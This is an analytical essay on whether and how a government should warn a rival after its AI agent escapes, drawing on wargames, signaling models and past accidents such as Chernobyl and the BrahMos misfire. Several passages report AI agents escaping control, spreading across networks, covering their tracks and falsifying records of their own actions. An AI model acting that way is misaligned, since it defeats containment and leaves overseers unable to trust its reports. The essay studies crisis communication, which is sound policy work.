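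The rule assumes that a government has one set of interests. But the minister who approved the contract may lose office over a warning that would help the country, and the contractor may lose its business. The US White House has preferred to let AI companies police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, so a warning to another government would also be evidence against its own policy. The companies have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. The same article, drawing on Axios reporting, describes their private planning for a major incident, including how they would educate a Congress that would probably try to slow or stop AI development.

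Officials with such interests can avoid giving a warning without lying, by not finding out what happened. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* acknowledges this weakness in its own proposal. The duty to notify begins when the government itself determines that something serious has happened, so a government can escape the duty by never making that determination. The paper concedes that no notification rule can close this gap on its own. In country A, a minister could leave the contractor's report marked "preliminary" until the copies showed no more activity or country B had found them.

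A legal duty may not overcome this reluctance to warn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggests that such systems may work better when those reporting have a shared interest in the result. Allied cyber agencies that expect to need each other's warnings have more of a shared interest than rivals do.

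A different difficulty is that nobody in country A can know on the first morning that *p* is 0.03. Some officials might put it at 0.005, which brings the total to 0.7, too low to justify a warning, while others put it at 0.2, which brings the total to 4.6. If both estimates are equally plausible, the average is about 0.1 and the total about 2.7, so under the rule country A should warn without waiting for the officials to agree.

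The rule also assumes that officials must decide now or never, but they can always wait another hour. As the copies spread, both harm to country B and discovery become more likely, but a warning can avert less of the loss. Suppose that after a week *p* and *q* have both risen to 0.9 and *B* has fallen to 0.5. The total is now 2.25, nearly twice what it was on the first morning, and four-fifths of it comes from the risk of discovery. A government that waits for an overwhelming case may therefore warn country B too late to do it much good.

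### What American players did when they were the victims

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players represent a government affected by an escaped AI system. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the principals committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks come in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories, and nobody understands why.

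*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that players' responses to an attack depended almost entirely on who or what was behind it. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war that called for pre-empting Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had caused it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

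Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. A warning from the country where the agents originated could have given them much of the information they lacked in the first turn. If that country was China, the warning might also have kept the United States from mobilising against it, which suggests *B* can be very large between rivals.

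All four groups of players thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI agent, and wanted to develop a back channel to Beijing before any crisis. They were also strongly concerned that China or other states would take advantage of the emergency if they knew the United States was in trouble, and asked for ways to deter them. Smith and colleagues do not record any group deciding what to tell Beijing, or whether to contact it before knowing who was responsible.

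The published findings include little about allies. Players wanted plans for rapid international cooperation because they doubted that diplomats could arrange it in time, but the report doesn't describe any decision about which allies to tell first or how much to tell them.

Two of the four groups discussed the public at length. They worried about panic and wanted messages prepared in advance, but couldn't agree on what people should do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Both groups agreed the government would have to communicate effectively either way.

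### What European officials did with a national champion

The 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France put participants closer to the position of a government sending a warning, although they dealt with criminal misuse rather than loss of control. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding and government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities but few safeguards appeared. Anyone could download it, so the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

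The officials had to consider acting against a company that their own government had promoted. Doing so meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage, because the company was a strategic asset. Country A would face the same problem if its escaped agent ran on a model from its leading AI company. The officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves and depended on what the developer chose to tell them, so a government in their position might pass on a warning that understated the danger.

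Participants debated whether to keep threat intelligence within small, trusted groups or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. The published summary does not record which option they preferred, and it does not mention contact with China or how the officials approached attribution. For communication during the crisis, participants found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the people most exposed than to issue a broad warning or stay silent. In country A's case, this would favour telling hospitals which software to disconnect over announcing that a dangerous AI system is at large.

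Participants spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. Both delays would use up hours when a warning is most useful.

### How much weight the games can bear

These exercises are good at showing what officials will ask for and where their plans conflict. The conflict between mobilising against China and cooperating with it came up in conversation among people with relevant experience, and a government can prepare for it now. RAND designed the games to explore a problem whose parts nobody yet understands well.

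The four Robot Insurgency runs can't show how likely a government is to send a warning. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. In the third run, only one of the 12 players had worked in government. RAND also chose many participants for their interest in AI, so they may have accepted the idea of a rogue agent more readily than a real cabinet would. Each session lasted two hours, required no preparation and carried no risk to anyone's career. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the four groups harder to compare.

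The exercise left out some of the hardest parts of the decision. In the second turn, players were told as fact that AI agents were responsible, whereas a real government would have to judge a claim that might be false. All the players acted for the United States, so the exercise showed that they wanted Chinese help but didn't test whether China would give it. RAND's later *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* brings together 26 games from five other scenarios. More games can show which concerns recur, but they can't put players under the pressure that a minister with something to hide would face.

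A better test of the sender's choice of whether to warn would need two teams. One would learn that its secret hacking tool had escaped, and each of its players would face a private penalty if the news came out. The other would see only the intrusions and decide how to respond. The organisers could then vary the chance of discovery and see whether the first team became more willing to confess.

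## What states did after earlier accidents that crossed borders

Officials who admit to a real accident take a risk that players in an exercise do not. In each of the cases below, outsiders knew or suspected that something was wrong before the responsible government told them. This seems to conflict with the rule *pB* + *qR* > *C*, under which even a selfish government should disclose an accident once discovery is likely.

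### Chernobyl, April 1986

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine explodes |
| 27 April | Soviet authorities evacuate the neighbouring city, Pripyat; radiation starts to rise at some Swedish measuring stations |
| 28 April, about 10 a.m. in Sweden | Sweden's radiation institute hears of raised levels at the Forsmark nuclear plant |
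| About 1 p.m. in Sweden | Swedish defence scientists name Chernobyl as one of five possible sources |
| 9 p.m. in Moscow | Soviet television reads out a four-sentence statement |
| Late on 28 April | Moscow notifies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body for nuclear matters |
| 9 May | Moscow agrees to send the IAEA daily radiation readings |

Staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant first thought their own plant was leaking. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), employees who had walked across open ground set off the alarms at the gate on their way out, and the plant evacuated everyone it could spare. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air samplers built to detect nuclear weapons tests. When it heard of the alarm at 12:15, it analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm, and the mix of radioactive elements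 showed that a reactor had failed somewhere. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union, and identifying the likely country took about 45 minutes.

Sweden's embassy then asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it more than once, according to the Kyiv Post. Time reported that they kept denying it to the Scandinavian countries for six hours before the broadcast, which came almost 68 hours after the explosion.

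The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had met that same day. The National Security Archive's published record, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), shows that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to make a press announcement quickly and that several colleagues agreed. It doesn't show leaders arguing for silence. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. When the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko suggested giving "our friends" special information because they bought Soviet reactor equipment, Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. The final decisions included a press announcement but didn't mention notifying other governments.

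That June, a source gave the Los Angeles Times (1986) a less flattering account, in which Gorbachev wanted to publish details but a majority chose to say as little as possible. The 42-word statement from the meeting fits this version rather well. It mentioned a damaged reactor and people receiving help, but not radiation. According to Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986), the Politburo heard the next morning that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed.

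Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, later blamed the delay on a failure to understand the accident's scale and to realise that contamination would leave the country. The record partly supports him. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the Politburo that Saturday's reports had been fairly calm, and that the assessment changed only when senior officials flew to the site. But Ryzhkov also said that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. Vilnius was then a Soviet city, so this didn't prove that the cloud had crossed a border, but the city is hundreds of kilometres from Chernobyl and was close to the Soviet border.

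### The BrahMos missile, March 2022

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. in Pakistan | Pakistan's air force picks up a fast-moving object over India |
| 6:50 p.m. | An unarmed BrahMos cruise missile crashes near Mian Channu, more than 100 km inside Pakistan |
| 10 March | Pakistan's military describes the incident to the press |
| 11 March | India acknowledges an accidental firing |
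| 12 March | Pakistan summons India's chargé d'affaires and demands a joint investigation |
| 23 August | India's air force announces that an inquiry has blamed three officers, who lose their jobs |

India probably didn't use the military hotline to warn Pakistan about the errant missile. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that India left the line between the two armies' top commanders unused while air force officials shut down missile systems to prevent another launch. An unnamed Indian source claimed instead that India had told Pakistan before the press briefing. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, replies that no official Indian statement mentions such a message. CASS has an obvious interest in the dispute, but India would have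 had good reason to publicise an early warning if it had sent one.

Those air force officials knew at once that a missile had launched, but they may not have known where it landed. India's defence minister told parliament only that "it was later learnt" that the missile had come down in Pakistan. In *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Christopher Clary suggests this uncertainty as one possible explanation for India's silence. Another is that India hoped Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, which could reveal its technology.

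Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong. A year later, the Indian government's lawyer, defending the dismissals in court, said the misfire could have led to war (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). Pakistan had some luck in interpreting the event, because it faced a single missile with no live warhead, at a calm time, and had the wreckage. Even so, it asked India whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the weapon (Dawn, *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch*).

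India and Pakistan had already agreed in 1991 that if either inadvertently violated the other's airspace, it would investigate promptly and tell the other's air force the results without delay. Clary thinks India's two days of silence appear to break that promise. But India has a partial defence, because the agreement requires it to share the results of an investigation. A government that hasn't finished investigating can claim it has nothing to send.

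Another agreement, from 2005, requires 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. It does not cover cruise missiles like the BrahMos or accidental launches.

Two years later, India and Pakistan had not agreed on any new measures for cruise missiles. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) attributes this partly to how little harm the episode caused. Nobody died, and India expressed regret and corrected its own procedures rather than agree to a joint measure, which would have meant conceding that Pakistan's criticism was right. After Chernobyl, by contrast, states adopted two treaties within five months. Governments may therefore write no rules after an AI incident that does little damage, even if it nearly caused a disaster.

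### SARS and COVID-19

| | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known cases | November 2002, in Guangdong province | December 2019, in Wuhan |
| Officials know of an outbreak | January 2003 at the latest | Late December 2019 |
| The World Health Organization (WHO) finds out | 10 February 2003, from rumours of a deadly illness | 31 December 2019, from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission |
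| China's government informs WHO | 11 February 2003, reporting about 300 cases and 5 deaths | 3 January 2020, two days after WHO asked |
| What followed | More than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths, in nearly 30 countries and territories | WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January; a pandemic followed |

China did not break any international reporting rule by keeping quiet about SARS in the first months. The health regulations then in force dated from 1969, and by 2002 they required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not cover a new illness. Ten days after China's first report, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

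A state's first message can be true and still mislead. China notified WHO of its SARS outbreak in February 2003. Two months later, Beijing's official count of cases jumped from about 40 to more than 300, and the country's health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts.

With COVID-19, the delay before the first contact was days instead of months, and new rules were in force. The argument since then has been about what China held back. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing from person to person, and people still dispute how early those officials had good reason to think so. Thailand had found a case on 13 January. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let laboratories elsewhere build their own tests without waiting for further official news.

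### The duty to report a nuclear accident

The IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

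The duty begins when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country that is or may be physically affected. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on to other members. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

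The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The government must promptly follow it with what it knows about

- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable;
- current and forecast weather;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
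- protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- how the release will probably behave over time.

The Convention requires only data "as then available", with updates at suitable intervals. A government can therefore report an *assumed* cause and correct it later, which removes the excuse that the 1991 air agreement allowed. It can also give information in confidence, which partly addresses the worry about public panic.

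The Convention's list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, and states "may" notify others of accidents outside that list. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that after many governments objected to this gap, the five recognised nuclear powers pledged to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The pledge is voluntary. The United States and the Soviet Union had already made each other a firmer promise about certain weapons accidents in a 1971 agreement. The conference also put off a Dutch proposal that countries voluntarily report any accident serious enough to need an off-site emergency response, whether or not contamination seemed likely to cross a border.

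The Soviet Union helped draft reporting guidelines that the IAEA published in 1984, but it did not promptly warn other countries in April 1986. Asked whether a treaty would have made a difference, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The guidelines became the basis of the Convention.

Two later events show how much room the obligation leaves.

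In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that weather modelling traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has one of the world's largest nuclear facilities, and that Russian authorities repeatedly denied any involvement. No country had accepted responsibility when the paper appeared. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that the IAEA had to ask Europe's monitoring networks for their measurements. The country responsible could argue that the release was too weak abroad to be of "safety significance", which the Convention leaves it to judge first.

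On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that when the IAEA got in touch, Russia answered that the Convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Convention has no such general condition, and its list of covered facilities begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located". If the device contained a reactor, as analysts at the Middlebury Institute thought, Russia's answer looks weak, though Russia also said that radiation in the region was at its natural level. Some Russian stations in the global network that detects nuclear tests had also stopped sending data, and by 13 August only two of the seven were transmitting. Russian officials blamed network problems.

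If an AI treaty left out military systems, country A could give the same reply about its agent. It could tell country B that the treaty does not cover the agent, just when country B most needs to know what the agent is.

### The duty to report an outbreak

WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, largely because of SARS. The new rules require each country to assess public health events on its territory and to notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if an event may be an international emergency.

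Four diseases need no further analysis: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A single case is enough. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials use a test in Annex 2 of the regulations, which has four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
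- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. The cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan could have met the test on the first two alone, whether the event was serious and whether it was unusual, since several patients were severely ill and nobody knew the cause. Officials did not need to establish whether the disease was spreading between people. A similar test for AI would let a government report a serious and unusual escape before it knew whether copies had reached other countries.

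The 24 hours start when the assessment ends, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly. A WHO compilation of proposed amendments (2023) includes a 48-hour limit on the assessment, which the United States, India and New Zealand supported; Russia and Malaysia backed similar wording. The version of Article 6 published by the Council of the EU still counts the 24 hours from the assessment and sets no time limit on it, although countries are expected under another part of the regulations to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

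A health ministry may also have to approve a notice before it goes to WHO. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office that sends notices first seeks the health department's approval, even for a confirmed case of a disease that must always be reported. The protocol does let the office discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before laboratory results arrive.

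The most useful change after SARS may be that WHO can now act on reports from other sources, including the press, without waiting for the country concerned to come forward. It can ask that country to verify the reports, and the country has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. WHO used this procedure to ask China about Wuhan on 1 January 2020. The nuclear convention gives affected states a right to ask for more information once a country has sent data, but it has no comparable procedure for a country that has said nothing.

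Good numbers on compliance are scarce, because nobody can count the events that governments never reported. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein et al., 2011) instead tested how officials decide whether to report. The study sent ten invented events to the national offices responsible for notifying WHO, and about three-quarters of them answered. When an expert panel thought an event should be reported, typically about 80% of the offices agreed. When the panel thought an event should not be reported, only about half agreed. So officials applying the four questions tended to report too much. Because the events were invented, the officials had no minister to persuade and their countries had no trade to lose. This suggests that the wording of the test is not the main reason real notices come late.

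### How far the comparison with AI goes

Sweden could trace the cloud because reactor fallout has a composition that nobody can disguise. Network traffic from an AI agent has no such signature. The agent uses the same stolen passwords and software flaws as a human intruder, and it may cover its tracks, as AISI's and OpenAI's agents did.

Radiation is also measured in agreed units, which helps officials make decisions quickly. Within days, Swedish officials could use readings in becquerels (radioactive decays per second) to set a limit for milk and advise keeping cows indoors. They noted afterwards that other countries had independently chosen reasonably similar limits. A virus's genome is similarly useful, because any competent laboratory can use it to make a test. After an AI agent escapes, a government could count copies, compromised machines or stolen passwords, but a hospital in another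 country couldn't use any of those counts to judge how worried to be.

However, an intruder on a network can also leave evidence abroad, sometimes more than a radioactive cloud does. A victim's logs can record each command and its time, and a rented server is tied to an account and a payment. A copy of the agent left on a foreign machine is evidence much like the missile wreckage at Mian Channu. Hugging Face recognised its intruder as an autonomous agent before OpenAI knew that its own test was responsible.

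This evidence suggests that a competent victim will probably discover a noisy agent. It gives less reason to expect that a small ministry would discover a quiet one in its network. Even Sweden, with 25 permanent radiation stations, learned of Chernobyl a day after levels began to rise, through alarms meant to protect workers at its own plant. Sweden was then able to use the wind direction to narrow the source to a short list of Soviet sites by lunchtime, but Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agent it had found. Even good physical evidence of a source may not lead to an admission, as it has not in the case of the ruthenium cloud.

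A duty to warn other countries can cover accidents at private companies. The nuclear convention requires a state to give notice of accidents at facilities of any "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", and an AI agreement could use the same words. In practice, though, a government may not know what has happened, even at a facility it owns. Chernobyl belonged to the Soviet state, but the reports Moscow received on the first day understated how serious the accident was.

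Of these cases, disease outbreaks are the most similar to an agent that copies itself, because a virus keeps multiplying while officials deliberate. A radioactive cloud thins out as it travels, and a missile lands only once. Suppose, for illustration, that the copies of country A's agent double every 12 hours. If its government waited as long as Moscow did in 1986 to disclose the accident, there would be about 50 times as many copies by then.

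## How a rival reads a warning, and how it reads silence

By the time country A's message arrives, officials in country B may already have found the intruder and drawn up a list of suspects. Suppose country A says that a contractor's AI agent has escaped, that nobody ordered it into country B's networks, and that country A needs help to stop it. If the two countries are rivals, country B's officials could read this in at least five ways.

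| Reading | What country B would believe | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| True accident | The message is accurate | Help with containment |
| Cover for an attack | Country A sent the agent on purpose and wants country B to hold back | Treat the intrusion as hostile and distrust any technical advice |
| Bluff | Country A is exaggerating the danger so that country B slows its own AI work | Carry on as before |
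| Dangerous lead | Country A has built something that country B can't match or withstand | Try to disable the project |
| Opening | Country A is distracted and some of its systems are down | Press an advantage elsewhere, or capture a copy of the agent |

The accident may also be genuine in the last two cases, so country A could convince country B that it was and still suffer for it. Evidence against one reading can support another. For example, proof that the agent was capable enough to escape by itself makes it less likely that the attack was staged, but more likely that country A has a dangerous lead.

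### What words alone can convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it requires no sacrifice from the sender and the receiver can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want different things, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges get wider as the two sides' preferences move apart.

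A standard version of their model shows why. Suppose the severity of an escape lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Country B wants its response to match the severity, while country A wants a response that is always 0.1 milder. If country B took exact figures at face value, country A would subtract 0.1 from each one. Country B would learn to add it back, and exact figures would become meaningless.

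Country A can still credibly say whether the severity is below or above 0.7. Country B responds at the middle of whichever range it hears, which is 0.35 or 0.85. At a true severity of 0.7, country A would like a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. At lower severities it prefers the milder response, and at higher ones it prefers the stronger response because it needs the help. It therefore gains nothing by lying. But if country A wanted responses at least 0.25 below the true severity, even this two-way message would not be credible, and country B should ignore it.

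According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, but nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rivals dealing with a runaway agent fall in between, since both want it stopped but country A also wants to limit the blame. Country B might therefore believe "this is serious, act now" while doubting a claim that the agent has reached only three servers.

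The model also assumes that country B knows which way country A would like to mislead it. Country B may not know this when the warning is about AI, because country A might understate the danger to avoid blame or overstate it to slow country B's AI programme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state worried about sabotage would spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. Such a state would be unlikely to invent a story about a system too capable to control, which suggests a real accident but does not reduce the suspicion of a bluff.

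### Acts that make a warning easier to believe

Governments can back up their words by doing something costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands, for example with a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money at the start, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

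Fearon explained how states show that they are willing to fight, whereas country A needs to show that it did not mean to attack. A sacrifice helps to show this only if it would hurt an attacker more than a government that has had an accident.

Sharing technical indicators probably does best on this test. Country A could hand over the addresses of the rented servers, the accounts that paid for them, the passwords the agent stole and the software flaw it used. Country B can check many of these against its own logs within hours. An attacker would be giving up its operation by sharing this information, while a government that has had an accident wants the copies of the agent gone anyway.

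Country B can check whether the list is accurate but not whether it is complete, so an attacker could give up forty servers and leave five off the list. An honest government's list may also be incomplete, and some entries may be wrong because AI agents can falsify records. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions. Country A should therefore state how sure it is of each item, so that an honest mistake looks less like a trick.

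If country A shuts down its own AI systems, country B has less reason to suspect a bluff, because A is giving up the same progress it would be trying to trick B into giving up. The shutdown does less to ease fears of an attack, since an attacker whose AI copies already run abroad loses little by switching off machines at home. Country B also has to be able to observe the shutdown, and a satellite photograph of a large data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. If country A's defences depend on the systems it turns off, the shutdown also shows rivals that it is vulnerable.

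Admitting fault in public commits the government to its account. If evidence later shows that the attack was deliberate, country A will have lied to its allies and its own citizens as well as to country B. That risk deters an attacker from making a false admission only if the truth is likely to come out and people at home can punish the government for lying. A public admission also exposes country B's leaders to demands for retaliation when they may have wanted to handle the matter quietly. Sending the private message first would usually be safer.

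### A worked example of a warning and of silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a warning should change country B's beliefs. The numbers here are illustrative.

Before hearing anything from country A, country B thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate attack and an 80% chance that it is an accident. It expects country A to send a warning after 60% of accidents, and otherwise to cover up the accident, hesitate or not know about it. It also expects country A to send a false warning after 30% of attacks, as cover. Out of 1,000 such intrusions, 200 would be attacks and 800 would be accidents.

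| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A warns | 480 | 60 | 60 / 540 = 11% |
| Country A is silent | 320 | 140 | 140 / 460 = 30% |

A warning cuts country B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to 11%, and silence raises it to 30%. The effect of a warning depends on how much more often warnings follow accidents than attacks. If country B thought attackers would warn as often as governments that had an accident, a warning would leave its estimate at 20%. If 60% of governments that had an accident would hand over a useful list of servers but only 3% of attackers would, receiving the list would lower the estimate to about 1%.

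Country B's initial estimate also matters. During a military crisis, it might start at 60%. The same warning would lower it only to 43%, which may still be high enough for some officials to want to strike back.

Now suppose the two countries sign a treaty requiring them to report accidents, and warnings then follow 95% of accidents. Attackers behave as before.

| Under the treaty | Accidents | Attacks | Chance of attack |
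|---|---|---|---|
| Country A warns | 760 | 60 | 60 / 820 = 7% |
| Country A is silent | 40 | 140 | 140 / 180 = 78% |

After the treaty, a warning is slightly more reassuring than it was before, but silence is much stronger evidence of an attack. If country B would retaliate once it thought an attack more likely than not, it would have tolerated silence before the treaty but would retaliate after it.

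That may be a useful threat against a government that is hiding an accident, but it is dangerous when the government hasn't noticed the accident yet, because no treaty can make it warn others about something it doesn't know has happened. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own test.

The 95% figure is therefore too high for the first hours. Suppose instead that country A warns after 95% of the accidents it *knows about*, and that it learns of more accidents as the days pass. The number of silent attacks stays at 140, because an attacker knows from the start what it has done.

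| Share of accidents country A has noticed | Accidents followed by silence | Chance of attack, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 25% |
| 90% | 116 | 55% |
| 100% | 40 | 78% |

An official in country B who applied the treaty's 95% on the first morning would put the chance of attack at 78%, when on these numbers it should be 25%. Silence should be treated as weak evidence of an attack at first and as stronger evidence as time passes. How quickly it should strengthen depends on how good country A's monitoring is, which country B may not know.

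Attackers may also adapt to the treaty. If staying silent exposes them, they have more reason to send a false warning. If they did so 80% of the time, a warning would lower country B's estimate only from 20% to 17%. To keep warnings informative, the treaty would then have to require evidence with each one, such as the list of servers.

### Why silence should reveal bad news, and why it often doesn't

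The worked example assumes how often a government stays silent. Economists in another branch of the field try to derive this from the government's incentives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a type of model that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each introduced in 1981. In these models, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever it hears.

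If everyone knows that a government has information about how severe its accident was, its silence reveals the severity. Suppose severity ranges from level 1 to level 10, each equally likely, and country A can prove the true level by releasing its logs. If country A said nothing, country B would at first assume the average, 5.5. Country A would therefore do better to release the logs if the level were 5 or below. Silence would then imply a level from 6 to 10, with an average of 8, so country A would also release the logs at level 6 or 7. The same reasoning repeats until level 10 is the only level at which country A gains nothing by releasing the logs, so country B can conclude from silence that the accident was level 10.

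In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher studying what company managers tell investors, showed that this process can stop halfway because the sender may have nothing to disclose and can't prove that it doesn't know something. Suppose there is a 50% chance that country A has not yet discovered how severe the accident is. Country A could then be silent because it doesn't know or because it has bad news. If it is silent, country B's best estimate of the severity is about 6.4. If A knows the severity is 6 or below, it still gains by releasing its logs, but at levels 7 to 10 it is better off staying quiet and letting B think that it may not know.

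The excuse of ignorance therefore protects the governments with the worst accidents. Better monitoring would weaken the excuse, since country B would find it harder to believe that country A hadn't noticed. But this gives governments a reason to keep quiet about how good their monitoring is.

Country B can reduce the ambiguity by asking country A about the intrusion and sending it the addresses the intrusion came from. Country A can then check them against its contractors' records, and the longer it goes without replying, the less plausible its claim not to know becomes. Country B should still be careful about inferring guilt from silence, because some governments don't answer in a crisis for other reasons, as American officials have found when their calls to Beijing went unanswered. A reply of "we are checking" would help, provided country B doesn't treat it as a confession.

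### The notice that did not reach the radar crews

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia beforehand, but according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*, the information got lost in the Russian bureaucracy.

Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains that the single missile's path fitted a plan to explode a warhead high in the atmosphere, which could have blinded Russia's radars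 before a larger attack.

The alarm reached the top of the chain of command. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites a former Russian diplomat who said the alarm activated President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the portable link through which he could authorise a launch. Officials in Moscow soon recognised the mistake and stood down.

People still disagree about how close this came to disaster. Wright says the launch led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. Peter Pry, an American military adviser, wrote that no leader of a nuclear power had ever opened such a briefcase in earnest before. BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) contrasts this with the views of two Russian specialists. Pavel Podvig, who researches disarmament at the UN, rates the danger at three out of ten and suggests that officials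 may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin said there was no danger at all.

PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details of the incident, and that its military sees the incident as proof that the system worked, because it stopped the alarm in time. An earlier PONARS Eurasia memo uses the incident to argue that Russia has no "dead hand", a machine that would launch missiles automatically on warning of an attack. Russia's secrecy makes it hard to confirm the most alarming accounts or accept the most reassuring ones.

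Whoever is right, a warning changes the estimate of an attack only for the people who receive it. Norway had sent its notice, but the radar officers hadn't received it and judged the rocket without it. Similarly, country A's warning about an AI system might reach country B's foreign ministry but not the military's cyber command, which would then be deciding whether to strike back while believing that country A had said nothing.

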